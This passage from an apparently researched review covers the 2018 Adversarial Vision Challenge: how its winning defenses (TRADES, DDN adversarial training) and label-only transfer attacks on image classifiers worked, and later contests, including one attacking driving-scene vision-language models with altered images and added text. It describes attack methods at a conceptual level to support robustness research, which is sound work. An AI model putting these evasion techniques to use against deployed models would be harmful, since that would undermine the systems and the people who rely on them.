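RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient and pulls the image back within the limit. These two adjust their own step size and differ in which error they increase. The third looks for the nearest point on the border between labels. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and uses the model's scores but not its gradients. An image counts as correctly labeled only if all four attacks fail, much as the challenge counted the best of five attacks.

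A fixed set of attacks takes little compute and gives results that other researchers can repeat, but it cannot adapt to a new defense, a weakness the challenge's organizers had wanted to avoid. Croce and colleagues address this partly by restricting which models RobustBench accepts. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, must give the same answer every time, and must not run an optimization procedure while it classifies, because defenses that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. The challenge shared only the second rule, so it could test models that RobustBench excludes, such as the MNIST model by Schott and colleagues, which uses gradient descent to search for the best explanation of each image.

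Croce and colleagues also invite researchers to submit results from attacks designed for a particular model, and the leaderboard lists the lowest known accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. One model on RobustBench has 44.78 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack that used an approximate gradient for part of the network reduced it to 42.25 percent. That correction is small compared with the change from 5 to 1.4 for Madry's model, but such corrections depend on somebody attacking a model individually.

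AutoAttack is still the usual choice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of the reference benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks. The benchmark's leaderboard has been less active. *VanillaBench* (2026) found 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 table and 20 in the one for L2 distance, and the newest in both dated from 2024. The L2 table uses a limit of 0.5, which is about 2.3 steps per color value when spread evenly across a CIFAR-10 image.

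Some researchers have also returned to measuring distances. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that flawed tests still create a false sense of security, and presents AttackBench, which compares attacks by the size of the perturbations they find within a limited number of queries. The challenge's attack score was similar, but AttackBench covers gradient-based attacks.

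## What the entries and results showed

Far more people tried to build robust models than to attack them. Brendel and colleagues report 352 participants in the robust model track, 96 in the untargeted attack track and 63 in the targeted attack track, with well over 3,000 submissions in total. The organizers had expected more entrants than in 2017. According to their proposal, 187 people worked on defenses that year, 153 on untargeted attacks and 107 on targeted attacks. If both sets of figures count individuals, the number of defenders almost doubled, while the number of participants in each attack track fell by about 40 percent. This imbalance was awkward because a model's score is trustworthy only if the attacks used to test it are strong.

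Five teams shared the top three places in the three tracks:

| Place | Robust model | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU |
| 2 | Wilson | csy530216 | ttbrunner |
| 3 | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR |

Petuum-CMU's members came mostly from the AI company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University. The JeromeR team consisted of Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann of ÉTS Montreal. Both teams placed in every track, and both used their own robust models as surrogates to attack other people's models.

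### What entrants started from

Brendel and colleagues proposed three sample models, all based on ResNet-50: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one and one with fixed internal noise. In the contest, only the adversarially trained model used ResNet-50, while the other two used the smaller ResNet-18. The adversarially trained model used adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes a network when its logits (raw scores for each label) differ between a photograph and an adversarial version of it.

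The untargeted track had five sample attacks. Two added random noise, one was a shortened Boundary Attack, and two were transfer attacks that used the adversarially trained ResNet-50 as their surrogate. The targeted track had three: the Boundary Attack, an attack that blended in a picture of the target class until the label changed, and the pointwise attack, which restores pixels to their original values as long as the label stays wrong. The organizers had also planned a transfer attack for the targeted track but left it out, though every entrant still had a robust surrogate model from the start.

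### The winning defenses

All three winning teams used adversarial training. They differed mainly in which adversarial examples they trained on.

Petuum-CMU won with a new method called TRADES, described in full in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. A model can fail under attack because it already mislabels the photograph, or because it labels the photograph correctly but the border with another label lies within the attacker's reach. Therefore

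robust error = natural error + boundary error,

where the natural error is the share of photographs that the model mislabels without any attack, and the boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that lie within a distance ε of a border.

Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between positive and negative on intervals of length ε. A classifier that matches this pattern exactly has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a border, so an attacker can always fool it. A classifier that labels every input positive is wrong half the time, but an attacker can't increase its error.

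TRADES trains a network on a loss with one term for each kind of error:

loss = L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)).

Here f(x) is the model's output for photograph x, y is the correct label, L measures the mismatch between two outputs or between an output and a label, and the maximum is over all images x′ within ε of x. The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered photographs. The second penalizes the model if its output changes anywhere near x, which pushes the border away from x. The algorithm searches for the worst x′ by adding a little random noise to the photograph and then taking several gradient steps. Without the noise, the search would start at x, where the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

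The loss that Madry's group used for adversarial training has only one term, the error on the worst image near x. With a two-term loss, the designer can set the balance between the terms through λ. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under white-box attack from 26.5 to 50.6 percent and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.3 to 81.7 percent.

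For the contest, Petuum-CMU trained three ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers in this way and added up their logits, giving half the weight to the largest. The team reported a lead of 11.41 percent over the runner-up in mean L2 distance. The official margin, based on medians, may have been different, since a few photographs that were very hard to attack could have inflated the mean.

Team Wilson, from Tsinghua University, trained its model on a mixture of adversarial examples. It made some with the gradients of the model being trained and prepared others with the gradients of three different networks. For the prepared examples, it stopped altering each image once the image fooled an earlier model that had undergone white-box adversarial training, so each perturbation was only as strong as needed. Without this early stopping, the prepared examples did not help.

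Wilson's final entry combined three networks. The team writes that this mainly restored accuracy on unaltered photographs, which adversarial training had reduced. That accuracy probably also counted towards the score.

JeromeR entered a single network and trained it on the nearest adversarial examples the team could find. This matched the contest's score more closely than Madry's method, which looks for the image with the largest error within a fixed distance. Finding the nearest adversarial example had previously been too slow for training, because the Carlini-Wagner attack has to search on each image for the right weighting between a wrong label and a small perturbation.

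*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduced DDN, an attack that avoids the weighting. At each step, DDN keeps the image at a set distance from the original and uses the gradient only to choose a direction. If the image fools the model, DDN reduces the distance by a small percentage; otherwise, it increases the distance. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than 10 minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for Carlini-Wagner, and found smaller perturbations.

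The team started from a network pretrained on full ImageNet and needed only nine passes through Tiny ImageNet. According to the results chapter, the team capped training perturbations at an L2 distance of 2.0, though the sample command in its published code sets the cap at 1.

### The winning attacks

JeromeR's untargeted attack began with eleven surrogate models, five trained normally and six adversarially. It took two directions from each, the plain gradient and the one found by DDN. In each direction, it moved the photograph further and further, querying the target model until the label changed, and then narrowed down the distance at which the change occurred. It kept the best result and refined it with the Boundary Attack (Rony and Hafemann, 2018, *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge*). If each of the 22 searches took about 15 queries, roughly two thirds of the 1,000 queries were left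 for refinement.

The adversarially trained surrogates mattered most. Rony and Hafemann found that the gradients of these surrogates led to the target model's decision boundary at a much shorter distance than those of ordinary networks. In the targeted track, the method often failed to find an adversarial example, and the attack then returned a training image of the target class.

Petuum-CMU, which won the targeted track, relied on surrogates even more. It ran three gradient attacks on its own TRADES models and kept the closest image that also fooled the target model. It used one ResNet-34 as the surrogate in the untargeted track and averaged the logits of two networks in the targeted track. The team found that the best surrogates balanced accuracy on normal photographs with robustness. The published algorithm needs to test only three finished images per photograph on the target model, although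 the team's code may have used more queries.

The other two teams improved the Boundary Attack's random search. Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University, who competed as csy530216, reduced the number of dimensions to search from 12,288 to 300. Their attack generated noise on a grid of 10 × 10 pixels in three colors, enlarged it to 40 × 40 and placed it in the middle of the image, where the main object usually is. The attack also kept a record of which directions had worked and varied those more. It started from an adversarial example found by a transfer attack with the organizers' ResNet-50.

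Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, competing as ttbrunner, guided their search with smooth noise and gradients from surrogate models. They noticed that the winning defenses of 2017 removed or disrupted fine-grained noise, so they expected smoother patterns to survive better. According to Brunner and colleagues, smooth noise alone cut the Boundary Attack's median distance by 25 percent, and gradients from the organizers' two ResNets cut the remaining distance by another 37 percent.

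AIcrowd lists the five best untargeted scores as 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293, without team names. If these are the final standings, JeromeR's large collection of surrogates and csy530216's more efficient random search scored almost equally well, and both were well ahead of Petuum-CMU. The team Degurechaff came fourth in both attack tracks. Its members write on TJUMM that they designed their attack to transfer better and then remove unnecessary noise.

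### How robust were the winners?

After the contest, the organizers tested the three winning defenses and two sample models, the ordinary ResNet-18 and the adversarially trained ResNet-50. They used the five sample attacks from the first round, the five best untargeted attacks from the final, and four gradient attacks with white-box access.

Brendel and colleagues found that the winning defenses improved substantially on the sample models against both sets of label-only attacks. These defenses also did better against white-box attacks, but only "to a small extent". The organizers call this a successful co-evolution of attacks and defenses.

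The attacks improved, and with 1,000 queries the winning ones came much closer to the results of white-box attacks than the sample attacks had. The evidence that the defenses improved is weaker. If a model gains a lot against label-only attacks but little against white-box ones, much of the gain probably comes from being harder to search or from differing from the attackers' surrogates, rather than from having decision boundaries farther from the inputs. Some of the improvement was real, however. On CIFAR-10, TRADES kept 56.6 percent accuracy under a 20-step white-box attack, compared with 47.0 percent for the model from Madry's group, and increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered TRADES's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

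"Co-evolution" is also a generous description. The organizers updated the opponents only twice, and TRADES and DDN are general methods that would have made sense without any particular opponent. Comparing first-round and final entries can't separate adaptation during the contest from good ideas teams already had.

Against the winning defenses, the smallest untargeted perturbations were clearly visible in images of a lighthouse and a bus, but not enough to mislead a person. In an image of a parking meter, they were hard to see. Targeted perturbations were much larger and contained recognizable parts of the target class, such as dog faces or pieces of pizza. This fits the organizers' hope that more robust networks would rely on features that people also use, but a few images are weak evidence.

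### Label-only attacks that relied on transfer

Every attack by the top three teams in either track used a surrogate model at some point, so the label-only contest was partly a test of transfer. Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, likewise recalls that most winning attacks were transfer attacks with several surrogates. The organizers, however, had argued that label-only attacks were much harder to defend against than transfer attacks, which ensemble adversarial training could stop.

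The organizers had underestimated what a better surrogate could do. The experiments with TRADES on CIFAR-10 include a direct comparison, in which the same TRADES model faced adversarial examples from different sources, all with the same limit on perturbation size:

| Source of the gradients | Accuracy of the TRADES model |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.6% |
| Ordinary surrogate | 87.6% |
| Adversarially trained surrogate | 70.1% |
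| The TRADES model itself (white-box) | 49.1% |

The attack lowered the model's accuracy by only one point when it used the ordinary surrogate, which supports the organizers' view. But it lowered accuracy by more than 18 points when it used the adversarially trained surrogate, almost half the drop it caused with full access to the model.

The contest also made good surrogates unusually easy to build. Every team knew the 200 labels and the training data, most used similar networks, and the organizers released a robust model. Someone attacking a commercial service may have none of this. In a test by Brunner and colleagues on full ImageNet, a transfer attack with an ordinary surrogate succeeded on 7 percent of images after 500 queries and on only 9 percent after 15,000. The success rate of their own attack, which used the same surrogate only as a guide, rose from 4 to 85 percent over the same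 range.

Queries still mattered in the challenge. JeromeR used them to compare directions and refine the best one, and the attacks by csy530216 and ttbrunner consisted largely of queries. Even Brunner and Diehl's crude attack with random smooth noise, which used no surrogate, finished in the top ten of the untargeted track. This suggests that the attacks ranked below it were weak, but it also shows that queries and one good assumption were enough to place that high. The organizers could have measured the contribution of queries by rerunning the winning attacks with a limit of, say, ten queries per photograph.

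### TRADES and label-only attacks up to 2026

TRADES became a standard method after the contest. *SORA* (2026) still uses it for comparison, with 1/λ set to 6, the value TRADES's inventors recommended for CIFAR-10. For the second term, this version uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compares its method with TRADES and later variants, including one from 2025. Because the second term doesn't involve the correct label, researchers can also apply it to unlabeled images, and several have used such images to improve adversarial training.

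Adversarial training has also spread beyond image classifiers. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites work that applies it to models combining images and text, and to language models that have to resist jailbreak prompts.

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy that gave TRADES its name still exists. *VanillaBench* found that the ten most robust models on each of its leaderboards were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the median ordinary network. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) recounts one explanation, which is that some features help a network predict the right label but change under tiny perturbations, so a robust network can't rely on them.

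Research on label-only attacks also continued, and the methods still divide as they did in the challenge. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* separates current methods into those that use surrogates and those that rely only on the target's labels. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) counts the Boundary Attack and ttbrunner's version of it among the early methods.

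A ray search attack measures how far the border is in one direction, then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. JeromeR's entry made the same measurement but took its directions from surrogate models. *GuidedRay* (2026) develops ray search for targeted attacks and cites a method that uses surrogate models to improve the search.

### Later contests

Yinpeng Dong, one of the two members of the csy530216 team, helped organize two later contests, neither of which kept the two-sided format. The first was held with the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu et al., 2021) reports that more than 1,600 teams took part. Teams could submit only attacks, which ran against fixed, adversarially trained models, including TRADES.

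The attacks had white-box access, with at most 100 gradient calculations and 200 predictions per image on average. The organizers fixed the size of the perturbation and counted how many images each attack made the models mislabel. They tested the leading teams on a second, secret set of models so that nobody could tailor an attack to them.

The six best teams finished between 50.89 and 51.10 percent. The third-placed team explained that the scores were so close because about half the images were easy to attack and 40 percent were nearly impossible, so the teams were competing over the remaining tenth. A distance score like the one used in 2018 would have measured differences on all the images. But white-box access tested the models much more strictly than 1,000 labels per image did.

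The 2026 contest at CVPR moved to models that answer questions about driving scenes from six camera images. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes how 54 teams altered the images and could also add text to the questions. In the first phase, the teams attacked a known model. In the second, half the score came from a model whose identity the organizers kept hidden. Teams could learn about that model only from the scores of their submissions, which were limited to two a day.

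This was closer to the 2017 contest than to the 2018 one because it made transfer an explicit part of the task. It also changed the ranking considerably. The team that led the first phase fell to fifth in the second phase, and the team in eighteenth place rose to second after adopting an image attack designed to transfer.
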